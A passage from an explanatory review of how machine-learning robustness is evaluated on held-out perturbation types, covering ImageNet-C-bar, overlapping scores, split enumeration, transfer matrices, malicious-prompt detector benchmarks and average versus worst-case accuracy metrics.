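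AutoAugment uses combinations of transformations that a search selected for clean accuracy. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the training images in other styles, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make difficult. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights. For ANT and the two DeepAugment rows, Mintun and colleagues used published networks trained with different settings, so the gains in those rows are less exact.

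Every augmentation method had a higher error on the new benchmark. Error rose by 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix, but the combination kept more than half of its gain over the baseline, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. One would expect this of Patch Gaussian, because it trains on noise and its distance to ImageNet-C's noise types is small.

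The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. Error rose from 19.4% to 21.0% for AutoAugment, from 11.1% to 16.0% for AugMix and from 17.0% to 23.8% for Patch Gaussian, while the baseline stayed at about 27%.

Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, is simply harder for any good model by testing five published networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three had errors 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had errors 0.1 and 1.1 points higher. This supports similarity as the explanation, but Stylized-ImageNet doesn't fit it well. Its painted textures look unlike any ImageNet-C corruption, yet it lost two thirds of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it may help mostly with fine-grained, high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new benchmark.

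The ranking of Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment reverses on both datasets. Patch Gaussian's error is 5.7 points lower than AutoAugment's on ImageNet-C but 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar. On CIFAR-10, it goes from 2.4 points lower to 2.8 points higher. Both reversals depend on very few corruptions. When Mintun and colleagues left out checkerboards and blue-noise samples, the errors on ImageNet-C-bar were 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for the baseline, so neither method had any real advantage. The CIFAR-10 reversal comes almost entirely from transverse chromatic aberration, the colour fringes that a poor lens produces, on which Patch Gaussian has an error of 59.5% and AutoAugment 31.8%. Without that corruption, their average errors would be 19.9% and 19.8%.

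The distance measure is also sometimes wrong. It places blue-noise samples far from ImageNet-C, although they are conceptually similar to impulse noise and every augmentation method in the table reduces the error on them. In contrast, even the strongest combination only reduces the baseline's error on inverse sparkles from 76.7% to 74.3%. A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions is better evidence about unfamiliar corruptions than ImageNet-C alone, but its average depends on which dissimilar corruptions it includes.

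Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to the training examples in ordinary machine learning, and corruptions to the test examples. Seen this way, both datasets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and some augmentation methods combine only about ten transformations. They recommend validating and testing on separate sets of corruptions that do not resemble each other. ImageNet-C's own four validation types, such as speckle noise, are too similar to its test types.

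### From synthetic blur to real blur

Similarity can also make a benchmark useful if its perturbations resemble those the system will meet. Taori and colleagues had questioned whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) answered in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that such gains can carry over. They collected 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs.

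The methods ranked similarly on synthetic and real blurs. A standard network had an average error of 65% on the synthetic blurs and 58.7% on the real ones. AugMix reduced these to 54% and 54.4%, and DeepAugment to 55% and 54.2%. Combining the two methods gave the lowest errors, 45% and 51.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions.

The figures support this for the order of methods but less well for the size of the gains. The combination improved on the standard network by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Each of the five augmentation approaches (speckle noise, style transfer, AugMix, DeepAugment and the combination) gained about 35% to 60% as much on real blur as on synthetic blur.

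Other natural shifts in the same study gave mixed results. On drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the combination reduced error from 63.9% to 53.2%. But augmentation hardly helped with photographs of shop fronts. A standard network trained on images from North America had an error of 27.2% on new images from there and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix reduced the error on French images by only 1.3 percentage points, and DeepAugment increased it by 2.4.

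Mintun and colleagues propose that gains transfer between synthetic and real corruptions when the two look alike, which might explain why earlier studies disagreed. The blur and shop-front results are consistent with this, since augmentations that change texture and sharpness do little to reproduce the look of French buildings. Neither study measured the distance between synthetic and real corruptions, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

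### The overlapping score

Another way to find out whether two perturbations are close is to train on one and test on the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, consider two corruptions to overlap when robustness to one goes together with robustness to the other. For corruptions c1 and c2, they compute the overlap in six steps:

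1. Apply c1 to one copy of the training set and c2 to another.
2. Train three networks with the same architecture and settings: m1 with images corrupted by c1, m2 with images corrupted by c2, and a standard network with clean images only.
3. Apply c1 and c2 to copies of the test set.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test set and on both corrupted copies.
5. Divide each network's accuracy on a corruption by its own clean accuracy, to get a robustness score R.
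6. Combine the scores into the overlapping score O.

The final formula is

O = max{0, ½ × [(R(m1, c2) − R(standard, c2)) / (R(m2, c2) − R(standard, c2)) + (R(m2, c1) − R(standard, c1)) / (R(m1, c1) − R(standard, c1))]}

The first fraction divides the gain in robustness to c2 from training on c1 by the gain from training on c2 itself. The second fraction swaps c1 and c2. If c1 and c2 are identical, both fractions are 1 and so is the score. If training on either corruption gives no gain in robustness to the other, the score is 0.

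Suppose c1 is Gaussian noise, c2 is shot noise, and the standard network has a robustness score of 0.50 on both (invented figures). Training on either noise raises the score on that noise to 0.90. Training on Gaussian noise also raises the score on shot noise to 0.85, so the first fraction is 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. Training on shot noise raises the score on Gaussian noise to 0.80, so the second fraction is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The overlapping score is the average of the two fractions, about 0.81. If shot noise were the held-out type, a network trained only on Gaussian noise could still get most of the benefit of training on shot noise.

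For that purpose, the separate fractions are more useful than the average, because overlap can be much greater in one direction than the other. Fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5, but a developer who trained on c1 and tested on c2 would have a mostly familiar test, while one who did the reverse would have a mostly new one.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. This required 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. Two network architectures gave very similar results. The noise types overlapped strongly with one another, and all the corruptions that damage texture, including noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, overlapped considerably.

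### Several votes for one kind of damage

A plain average counts every type equally, so when types overlap, a method that fixes one kind of damage is credited for it several times. Laugros and colleagues demonstrate this by dividing ImageNet-C into two groups, the eight types that overlap most (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They measured corruption error, which is a network's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. They also tested two new corruptions that had no overlap with any ImageNet-C type: a single-colour border around the image and a single-colour square that hides part of it.

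| Method | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods improved more on the overlapping types than on the others. Laugros and colleagues link this to the imbalance in ImageNet-C, which researchers had used to judge how robust these methods were.

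The imbalance can change which method ranks first. ANT is better than AugMix on the eight overlapping types (60 against 66, where lower is better), and AugMix is better on the other seven (65 against 68). A plain average over all 15 types favors ANT, with 63.7 against 65.5. If the eight overlapping types together counted as one type, the average would favor AugMix, with 65.1 against 67.0. ANT ranks first only when the overlapping group has more than one third of the total weight, and in ImageNet-C it has 8/15, or 53%. Results on ImageNet-C-bar are consistent with this, since ANT's error is 0.4 points lower than AugMix's on ImageNet-C but 1.5 points higher on the dissimilar ImageNet-C-bar.

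Giving eight types a single vote is extreme. Noise and blur are different problems, and a camera that often produces both may justify the larger weight. Laugros and colleagues argue that robustness to different blurs is in general no more valuable than robustness to changes in lighting, and they suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. This would remove the duplicate votes, but each remaining corruption would still get an equal vote, however common or rare it is in practice.

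The last two columns of the table show that a benchmark can omit a kind of damage. Stylized-ImageNet, ANT and DeepAugment all did worse than the standard network on borders and obstructions, although all three did better on ImageNet-C. AugMix was slightly better than the standard network on borders and no different on obstructions. A user who chose DeepAugment for its ImageNet-C score would get the best of these five networks for noise and blur, but it would handle a partly covered lens worse than the other four.

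### Unseen directions of shift

When the directions in which data shift can be written down exactly, researchers can work out how well any method could do on unfamiliar directions. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) does this for a linear model that predicts a number Y from several inputs X. In each environment, the inputs are X = A + η, where A is the shift specific to that environment and η is noise. The outcome is Y = β*·X + ξ, where ξ is also noise. The coefficients β* are the same in every environment, but hidden causes may link η and ξ, so an ordinary regression can misestimate β*.

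Comparing environments helps with this problem only in part. If the first input shifts between training environments, the accompanying change in Y reveals its coefficient. If the second input never shifts, many values of its coefficient fit the training data equally well. Kostin and colleagues call the robust risk, meaning the highest expected error over all the shifts that might occur, partially identified in this case. The training data are compatible with a whole set of possible risks, and no amount of data from the same environments would narrow it down to one. They therefore take the worst case over every model that fits the data, which they call the worst-case robust risk. For a predictor with coefficients β it equals

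γ′(C + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² + γ(β_S − β)ᵀM(β_S − β) + expected error on unshifted data

In the middle term, β_S is the part of β* that the training shifts reveal, M describes the test shifts along directions seen in training, and γ is the strength of those shifts. In the first term, R contains the unseen directions, γ′ is the strength of the test shifts along them, and C bounds the size of the unknown part of β*.

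In the formula, γ′ is zero when all shifts are in familiar directions, and the best achievable risk levels off as the shifts become stronger. If there are unseen directions, the first term is at least γ′C², so even the best predictor's risk keeps growing with γ′. For large unseen shifts, the best predictor gives no weight to the inputs along those directions.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The full dataset has 162,751 cells and 622 genes, and includes environments in which biologists had suppressed a single gene. The researchers selected 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells. They used each of the 28 in turn as the outcome, with the three genes most closely related to it as inputs.

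Each outcome gene had three training sets, each with 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had one of the other two input genes suppressed, and the rest were new cells with the same gene suppressed as in training. This gave 12 combinations of training and test set for each outcome gene, and 336 in all. Within each combination, the researchers also varied the strength of the shift by testing first on the cells closest to the untreated average and then including more distant ones.

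They compared their predictor, which minimises an estimate of the worst-case robust risk, with ordinary least-squares regression and three existing robust methods. Two of these, anchor regression and DRIG, protect against stronger versions of the shifts in the training data. The third, invariant causal prediction, looks for inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same across environments.

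Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test set had no unseen shifts. When unseen shifts made up 33% or more of the test set, both did worse than ordinary regression, which has no protection against shifts. The new predictor had the lowest error in these cases, and its lead grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose considerably.

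Anchor regression outperformed ordinary regression on familiar suppressions but did worse on a mixture, so a paper's recommendation between these two older methods would have depended on which test it used. The new predictor's advantage may not carry over to other problems, because the theory behind it assumes linear relations and the experiment used one dataset. The reversal between the older methods does not depend on that advantage.

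If a report gives the errors on familiar and unseen shifts separately, readers can work out how the methods rank for any mixture of the two, as they could for any share of JPEG images in the earlier example of methods A and B. They can't work out where the ranking changes from a single figure for the whole test set.

### New families of text changes

A large held-out set can also consist mostly of perturbations similar to the training ones. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports how many of his held-out types share no mechanism with the training types. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activations into a code in which only a few features are active. Sometimes an important change in the text, such as "3 doses" becoming "8 doses", hardly changes the code. Balogh adds a training penalty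 that makes the code respond more evenly to such changes.

He groups pairs of sentences into families by the type of perturbation that distinguishes the two sentences, such as a swapped number, a negation or a typing error. The main measure is the average response of the weakest fifth of the pairs, where a pair's response is the size of the change in the code relative to the size of the original code. Across 16 families, the new training raised this measure by 0.056 for the language model GPT-2, 0.133 for Gemma 2 and 0.131 for Qwen 2.5.

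Balogh then tested the same autoencoders on 72 perturbation families he had not used in training. Of these, 18 had no mechanical overlap with the training families, which implies that the other 54 had some. He found an improvement of the same order of magnitude, including on the 18.

The separate result for the 18 matters because they are only a quarter of the held-out set, so the average over all 72 could have risen without any improvement on them.

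Gains can be smaller on a new kind of text even when the kind of change is familiar. Balogh also tested pairs from chest X-ray reports, where the measure for Qwen 2.5 rose by only 0.0099 on negation, one of the training families, compared with the average of 0.131 above. The comparison is rough because the weakest responses may start from a different level in the two kinds of text. A stronger response in the code also does not guarantee better predictions. On pairs of X-ray reports that differed only in left and right, classifiers using the new code showed no clear gain for GPT-2 or Qwen 2.5 and did worse for Gemma 2.

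## Evaluating every possible split

A robustness result from a single split depends partly on which perturbation types the researchers chose to hold out. To measure this, they can repeat the experiment for every possible split of the same size. If a method wins on nearly all of these splits, its advantage does not come from the choice of held-out types, but if it wins on only half, a different choice could have reversed the conclusion.

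### The procedure

Suppose there are n perturbation types and the researchers want to hold out k of them at a time. They take four steps:

1. List every set of k types that they can draw from the n.
2. For each set, train every method from scratch on the other n − k types, without using the k held-out types to choose hyperparameters.
3. Measure each method's accuracy on the k held-out types, and compute the average, the minimum or both.
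4. Report how these scores are distributed over all the splits, and the share of splits on which each method comes out ahead, with ties counted separately.

The median, a low percentile and the minimum over the splits are more informative than the mean, which would hide most of what the procedure reveals. It also helps to name the held-out types in the worst splits.

Retraining for each split gives several scores for the same type. When three of 15 types are held out, fog is held out in 91 splits, so each method gets 91 accuracies on fog, each from a network trained on a different set of 12 types. Researchers can use these to check whether accuracy on fog falls when snow and frost are also missing from training.

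A faster version skips the retraining. It takes the score matrix of existing models and computes the average or minimum for every subset of k columns, which takes seconds. Because each model has only one score for each type, such as fog, this version shows how a conclusion depends on the types in the test but not on the types in the training set. It also requires that none of the columns was a training type.

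### Counts and cost

The number of splits is n!/(k!(n − k)!). For the 15 types in ImageNet-C, it grows quickly with k.

| Types held out, of 15 | Number of splits | Splits that hold out one given type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 105 | 14 | 13% |
| 3 | 455 | 91 | 20% |
| 5 | 3,003 | 1,001 | 33% |
| 7 | 6,435 | 3,003 | 47% |

Comparing two methods on all 455 splits with three held-out types requires training 910 networks. Laugros and colleagues took two weeks on one graphics processor to train the 30 networks they used to compute their overlapping scores. At that rate, 910 networks would take about 14 months. Tuning with 20 hyperparameter settings and three repetitions, as in DomainBed, would raise the total to 54,600 networks, more than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained for their whole study.

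Holding out whole families of perturbations reduces the number of splits. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) studies models that predict the effects of gene perturbations in cells. Gene perturbations differ from changes to a classifier's inputs, but the splits are counted the same way. The researchers sorted the perturbations into eight families of genes and held out each family in turn, which took 96 retrained models across 12 model configurations. Holding out every pair of families would have taken 336.

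Training on every subset is feasible when the networks are small. Mintun and colleagues did this with nine simple image transformations, which gave 512 augmentation schemes. However, they tested all the networks on the same list of corruptions, rather than testing each network on the transformations omitted from its training.

When evaluating every split takes too much compute, researchers can draw splits at random. If a method wins 60% of 50 splits drawn from the 455, its estimated share over all 455 is 60%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. A very small sample may include no split that holds out an important type. If researchers draw five splits that each hold out three types, there is about a one-in-three chance that none holds out fog.

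A planned sample avoids this. Dividing the 15 types into five groups of three and holding out each group once tests every type with only five splits. A larger plan uses 35 of the 455 possible splits, chosen so that each type is held out seven times and each pair of types is held out together exactly once. A solution to Kirkman's schoolgirl problem, a mathematical puzzle from 1850, provides such a set.

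*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests all 30 ordered pairs of corruptions but only a sample of the longer sequences. Its networks were trained on images with one of six corruptions, or none, and tested on images with several corruptions applied one after another. There were too many longer sequences to test them all, so the researchers sampled 40 of the 120 sequences of three corruptions, and 30 sequences each of four, five and six, to keep the lengths roughly balanced. A plain random sample from all 1,950 sequences would have been mostly the longest ones, since 1,440 contain five or six corruptions.

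Random splits of perturbation types have a similar imbalance, because few of them are hard tests. Only one of the 455 splits, the one that holds out all three noise types, removes an entire ImageNet-C family from training. The blur, weather and digital families have four types each, so at least one member always stays in the training set. An average over all 455 splits therefore mostly describes performance on types with a relative in training. To support a claim about an unfamiliar family, researchers need to add the four splits that each hold out a whole family and report them separately.

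### Methods A and B on two types at a time

The version that needs less compute is enough for the invented methods A and B, because they trained on the same perturbation types and those didn't include any of the four types in the columns. There are six ways to choose two of those four types to test them on.

| Held-out types (invented data) | A, average | B, average | A, minimum | B, minimum | Winner on both metrics |
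|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur | 87.5 | 69 | 85 | 68 | A |
| Noise, fog | 85 | 68 | 80 | 66 | A |
| Blur, fog | 82.5 | 67 | 80 | 66 | A |
| Noise, JPEG | 62.5 | 65 | 35 | 60 | B |
| Blur, JPEG | 60 | 64 | 35 | 60 | B |
| Fog, JPEG | 57.5 | 63 | 35 | 60 | B |
| Mean over the six splits | 72.5 | 66 | 58.3 | 63.3 | – |

A wins three of the six splits and B wins the other three under either metric. Averaged over all six splits, A has the higher average accuracy (72.5 to 66), and B has the higher minimum accuracy (63.3 to 58.3).

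The averages of 72.5 and 66 are the same as in the full table, because every type appears in the same number of splits. The minimums are different. B's minimum over all four types is 25 points higher than A's (60 to 35), but its mean lead over the six splits is only 5 points. Half the splits leave out JPEG compression, and A has a high minimum on those.

The share of splits that A wins also depends on k. By average accuracy, A wins three of the four tests with one type, three of the six with two types, and all four with three types. By the minimum, it wins three of four, three of six, and one of four. An evaluator who chose k and the metric after seeing the matrix could report that A wins 100% or 25% of the splits.

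When k of n types are held out, each type appears in k/n of the splits, so a serious weakness on one type can look minor. Suppose method A is 5 points better than B on 14 of 15 types and 40 points worse on fog. With three types held out, A has the higher average on 364 of the 455 splits, or 80%. It loses by 10 points on each of the 91 splits that include fog. Reporting only that A wins 80% of splits would hide the fact that fog causes every loss, so a report should also name the types that the lost splits have in common.

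### Why the spread is not a standard error

The 455 splits all draw on the same 15 perturbation types, so they are not 455 independent tests. About half of all pairs of splits share at least one held-out type, and any two splits share at least nine of their 12 training types. Fog, for example, is held out in 91 splits, so a mistake on fog lowers the score in all of them.

For the cheap version, the size of this effect follows from a formula. Let S be the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the n types. The standard deviation of its average accuracy across the splits is then

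S × √((1 − k/n)/k)

With 15 types and three held out, the standard deviation of the 455 possible held-out averages is 0.52 S, where S is the standard deviation of the scores across types. Someone who treated the 455 averages as independent would divide by √455 and report a standard error of 0.024 S. But if the 15 types were a random sample of the perturbations the system might encounter, the standard error of the mean would be S/√15, or 0.26 S, more than ten times as large.

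A's average lead over B is 6.5 points. The standard error of that lead is 4.7 points if the six splits are treated as independent, but 10.6 points if it is calculated from the four perturbation types. Four types are too few to show that A would have the higher average on other perturbations.

Even the larger figure is optimistic, because benchmark designers choose perturbation types that they can think of and program, rather than drawing them at random. A new perturbation may differ from all of these types in the same way, and no split of the existing list would reveal that. The distribution over splits shows only how much the result would have changed if the researchers had divided the same types differently.

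### Training on one type and testing on the others

A transfer matrix covers some of the possible splits and takes little compute. Building one involves training a model on each of the n perturbation types and testing it on all of them, so each method needs n models. The diagonal contains each model's score on the type it was trained on, and the other cells contain held-out scores.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, made such a matrix for five types of adversarial attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three types limit changes to the pixels. L∞ limits the largest change to any value, L2 limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, and L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes. Of the other two, one limits changes to the image's JPEG representation and the other limits the size of an elastic distortion. The researchers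 tested every network on 32 combinations of attack type and strength.

Networks trained on strong elastic distortions generally became more accurate on those distortions but less accurate on all four other types. Training on L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy than training on L∞ attacks when tested on L∞, but higher accuracy on everything else. A test with only L∞ attacks would therefore favour L∞ training, but it would not be a held-out test for a network trained on L∞. L2 training did better on the three types that neither network had trained on.

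The strengths included in the matrix also affect the results. When Kang and colleagues deliberately selected a skewed range of strengths, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, dealt with this problem by adjusting six natural perturbations until each lowered a standard network's accuracy by about 10 points. Perturbations that lower accuracy by the same amount can change the image by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared pixel change was 12 for Gaussian noise and 603 for a wave-like distortion.

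Gulshad and Smeulders found better transfer than Kang and colleagues did. Across six image datasets, training on either elastic distortion or occlusion (covering part of the image) improved accuracy on the other natural perturbations, except that elastic training did not help with Gaussian noise on three of the datasets. The two studies are hard to compare directly because only Kang and colleagues trained on adversarial attacks to measure this transfer.

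They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on four of the six types, which is one of 15 possible splits with two types held out. Its accuracy on the four training types was on average 1.4 points below the standard network's clean accuracy. On the held-out types, blur and waves, it was 3.6 and 5.1 points below. Since each type originally lowered accuracy by about 10 points, the network recovered about 8.6 points on the training types and 5.6 on the held-out types, or about two-thirds as much. The other 14 splits could give a larger or smaller difference.

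Noise can also be a good corruption to train on. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalised well to unseen corruptions and easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, so the overall benchmark score is not entirely a held-out result.

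A transfer matrix can't replace the full enumeration, because results for single types may predict results for combinations poorly. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) used corrupted photographs to teach a network to recognise images unlike its training data. Fifteen corruption types can form 32,767 different training sets, and they tried 24: each type alone, five groups of three, three groups of five, and all 15 together. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that the network detected while accepting 95% of the familiar ones.

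Training on elastic distortion alone gave a detection rate of 77.9%, but training on the group of three that included it gave only 58.4%. Another group of three reached 76.8%, although none of its members exceeded 34.9% alone. The five groups of three, out of 455 possible, ranged from 48.7% to 76.8%. Detecting foreign images is a different task from classifying corrupted ones, so the differences may not be as large in classification. But they show that a training type that gives good results alone can give worse results when two others are added.

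### Altered numbers in factual claims

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) combined a transfer matrix with leave-one-out evaluation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to decide whether evidence supports a claim containing a number. Their six perturbation types rewrite the number in words (numeration), add "about" (approximation), replace the number with a range, negate it, mask its digits with # symbols, or substitute a random value.

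Many of these perturbations, unlike fog added to a photograph, also change the correct label. For example, a true claim that unemployment fell to 3.5% becomes false if a perturbation changes the rate to six percent. The table shows percentage accuracy on claims that a perturbation changed from true to false.

| Type in the test | Trained on all six types | Trained on the other five | Trained on one other type, lowest to highest |
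|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 95.7 | 97.8 | 24.5 to 95.7 |
| Numeration | 96.3 | 62.0 | 17.6 to 76.9 |
| Range | 95.8 | 95.3 | 26.3 to 95.8 |
| Negation | 98.1 | 67.3 | 7.7 to 26.9 |
| Masking | 100.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 to 58.8 |
| Random value | 99.5 | 94.0 | 39.4 to 96.8 |

Aarnes and Setty conclude that the gains from training generalise to unseen perturbation types. The leave-one-out results support this for approximation, ranges and random values, where accuracy stays at 94% or higher. When numeration is held out, the model scores below the 69.6% it gets without fine-tuning. They explain that masking has to be in the training set because no other type contains its pattern of # symbols. The mean of the six held-out scores is 71.6%, compared with 97.6% for the model trained on all six types. A paper with only one split could have reported a score as low as 13.4% or as high as 97.8%, depending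 on which type it held out.

Training on more perturbation types did not always help. The model trained on random values alone scored 58.8% on masking, while the model trained on random values and four other types scored 13.4%. The random-only model averaged 70.4% on the five types other than random values, compared with 67.2% on the same five for the leave-one-out models, each tested on the type missing from its training set. Aarnes and Setty trained each model once, so chance variation in training may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is less likely to explain a 45-point gap on 216 masked claims.

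Approximation looks like the easiest type to hold out only when the test is limited to altered claims that are false. When Aarnes and Setty tested true claims that stayed true after the change, the model trained without approximation scored only 54.0%. It had apparently learned to treat an altered number as a sign of a false claim, even when the change only added "about". For the three types with equal numbers of true and false test claims, held-out accuracy averaged over both kinds is 75.9% for approximation, 77.6% for numeration and 80.5% for ranges, so approximation goes from the best of the three to the worst.

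Six types can form 62 training sets that include at least one type and leave at least one out. Aarnes and Setty trained on only 12 of them, the six with one type and the six with five. They say that repeating the evaluation for more than 20 model configurations would have required too many resources.

All six types change the claim and leave the evidence alone, so no split of them could have exposed a weakness that came from changing only the claim. Aarnes and Setty also used VitaminC, a dataset of claims paired with earlier and later versions of a Wikipedia sentence, where the number changes in the evidence. The model trained on all six types was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the model without fine-tuning. The trained model checked whether two numbers were roughly equal, so it accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim of more than $25 million. Training on both datasets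 fixed the problem, but the researchers knew to do this only because they had tested a change outside their original list.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Researchers who build detectors for malicious prompts have applied leave-one-out evaluation to datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to separate ordinary requests from attempts to misuse or manipulate the model. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for the leave-one-out tests, which left 17.

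Ordinary cross-validation divides the prompts at random, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test. With this split, the main classifier had an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. With activations from four different language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

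One possible reason for the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This does not fully explain the gap, since the datasets with both kinds of prompt also had large losses. Removing 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the result, and he does not claim that these features cause the gap.

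Accuracy on the held-out dataset ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% for the main classifier, a linear model. Fomin also tested a small neural network, and which model does better depends on the aggregation metric. The linear model has the higher mean accuracy over the 17 datasets, at 80.6% against 79.7%, but the neural network is more accurate on 11 datasets, less accurate on four and tied on two. The linear model has the higher mean because of one dataset of malicious emails, of which it detected 71.4% and the neural network 45.8%. Without that dataset, the neural network would have the higher mean by 0.7 points.

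David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and five classifiers. They report that accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. Elsewhere in the paper, the 0.01 describes AUC, so the two spreads are not strictly comparable. They conclude that the choice of held-out dataset matters more than the choice of classifier.

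Part of the large spread comes from the decision threshold. Of the 29 datasets, 22 contain only one kind of prompt, and the researchers used the same threshold for all of them to imitate a detector used without recalibration. On one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five classifiers had accuracies below 3% because they flagged almost everything as malicious. A different threshold could raise accuracy there and lower it on datasets of malicious prompts.

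Every classifier was the best on at least two datasets. In their table, MultiMax, which reads activations from the whole prompt, won outright on eight datasets, a linear classifier that reads only one position won on five, and the other three classifiers won on nine in total. Seven datasets were ties. MultiMax had the highest accuracy over all the prompts, at 82.1%, but on one dataset of malicious prompts it detected 6.6%, while the linear classifier detected all of them.

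A perturbation changes the same inputs in one specified way, so a drop in accuracy has a known cause. But two datasets can differ in topic, format, source, labelling and share of malicious prompts at once, so a low held-out score cannot be traced to any one difference. The results are useful here because they come from actual retraining and cover every dataset in the collection, but their spread is weak evidence of how much accuracy would vary across typing errors or rewordings of one set of prompts.

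The two kinds of evaluation share some problems. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the loss in real use if the others were built in a similar way, just as holding out Gaussian noise is a mild test when shot noise stays in training. He also notes that the procedure needs one training run per dataset. Each run takes minutes for his linear classifier, but fine-tuning a large model that many times could be impractical.

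### Choosing a favourable split

A researcher who sees the scores before choosing the split can often pick one that favors their preferred method. Testing on noise and blur gives A a lead of 18.5 points over B in average accuracy, while testing on fog and JPEG compression gives B a lead of 5.5 points. The researcher could accurately report either result and describe the test types as held out.

A researcher can end up reporting only a favorable split without meaning to mislead. They may try one split, suspect a fault in the experiment when the new method loses, and try another. If two methods are equally good and chance decides each comparison independently, a given method has a 97% chance of winning on at least one of five splits. Readers see only the published split, so it looks like a single fair test.

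Fixing the split before training prevents researchers from choosing it for its result. They can use an existing list, hold out families by a stated rule, or draw the split at random and publish the random seed. A single random split may still be unrepresentative.

Publishing the accuracy on every held-out type helps even when the researchers can do only one training run per method. Readers can then compare the methods on every subset of the held-out types, without retraining, and see which subsets reverse the ranking. Researchers who have retrained on many splits can also report where their headline split ranks among them, for example that it gave their method its 12th-largest lead out of 455. If the winner changes from split to split, they can look for the types responsible. For example, when A and B are tested on two types at a time, A wins unless one of the two is JPEG compression.

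## Average, minimum and per-input worst-case accuracy

After choosing the held-out types, an evaluator has to summarize a model's results on them in one number. The evaluator can compute the average and the minimum from the score matrix alone. Per-input worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. Computing it requires a record of which inputs the model got right under each type. Papers on adversarial attacks often call this metric union or ensemble accuracy.

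### Formulas and their order

Suppose a test has m inputs and n perturbation types. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the model classifies input i correctly under type j, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy on type j is a(j) = (1/m) × Σᵢ c(i, j), and the summaries are

average = (1/n) × Σⱼ a(j)

minimum = minⱼ a(j)

per-input worst case = (1/m) × Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j)

The minimum is the lowest of the accuracies for each perturbation type, where each accuracy is an average over inputs. For the per-input worst case, the lowest result across types is taken for each input, and these results are then averaged.

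This difference fixes their order. For any input i, the lowest of the values c(i, 1) to c(i, n) cannot exceed c(i, j), whichever type j is. Averaging both sides over all inputs shows that the per-input worst case cannot exceed a(j). Since this holds for every type, it also holds for the type with the lowest accuracy. The lowest of several numbers cannot exceed their mean, so

per-input worst case ≤ minimum ≤ average

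If a model has 80% accuracy on the same 100 images under each of two perturbations, its average and minimum accuracy are both 80%. If it gets the same 20 images wrong under both, its per-input worst-case accuracy is also 80%. If it gets a different 20 wrong under each, it classifies only 60 images correctly under both, so its worst-case accuracy is 60%. With independent errors, worst-case accuracy would be about 64%.

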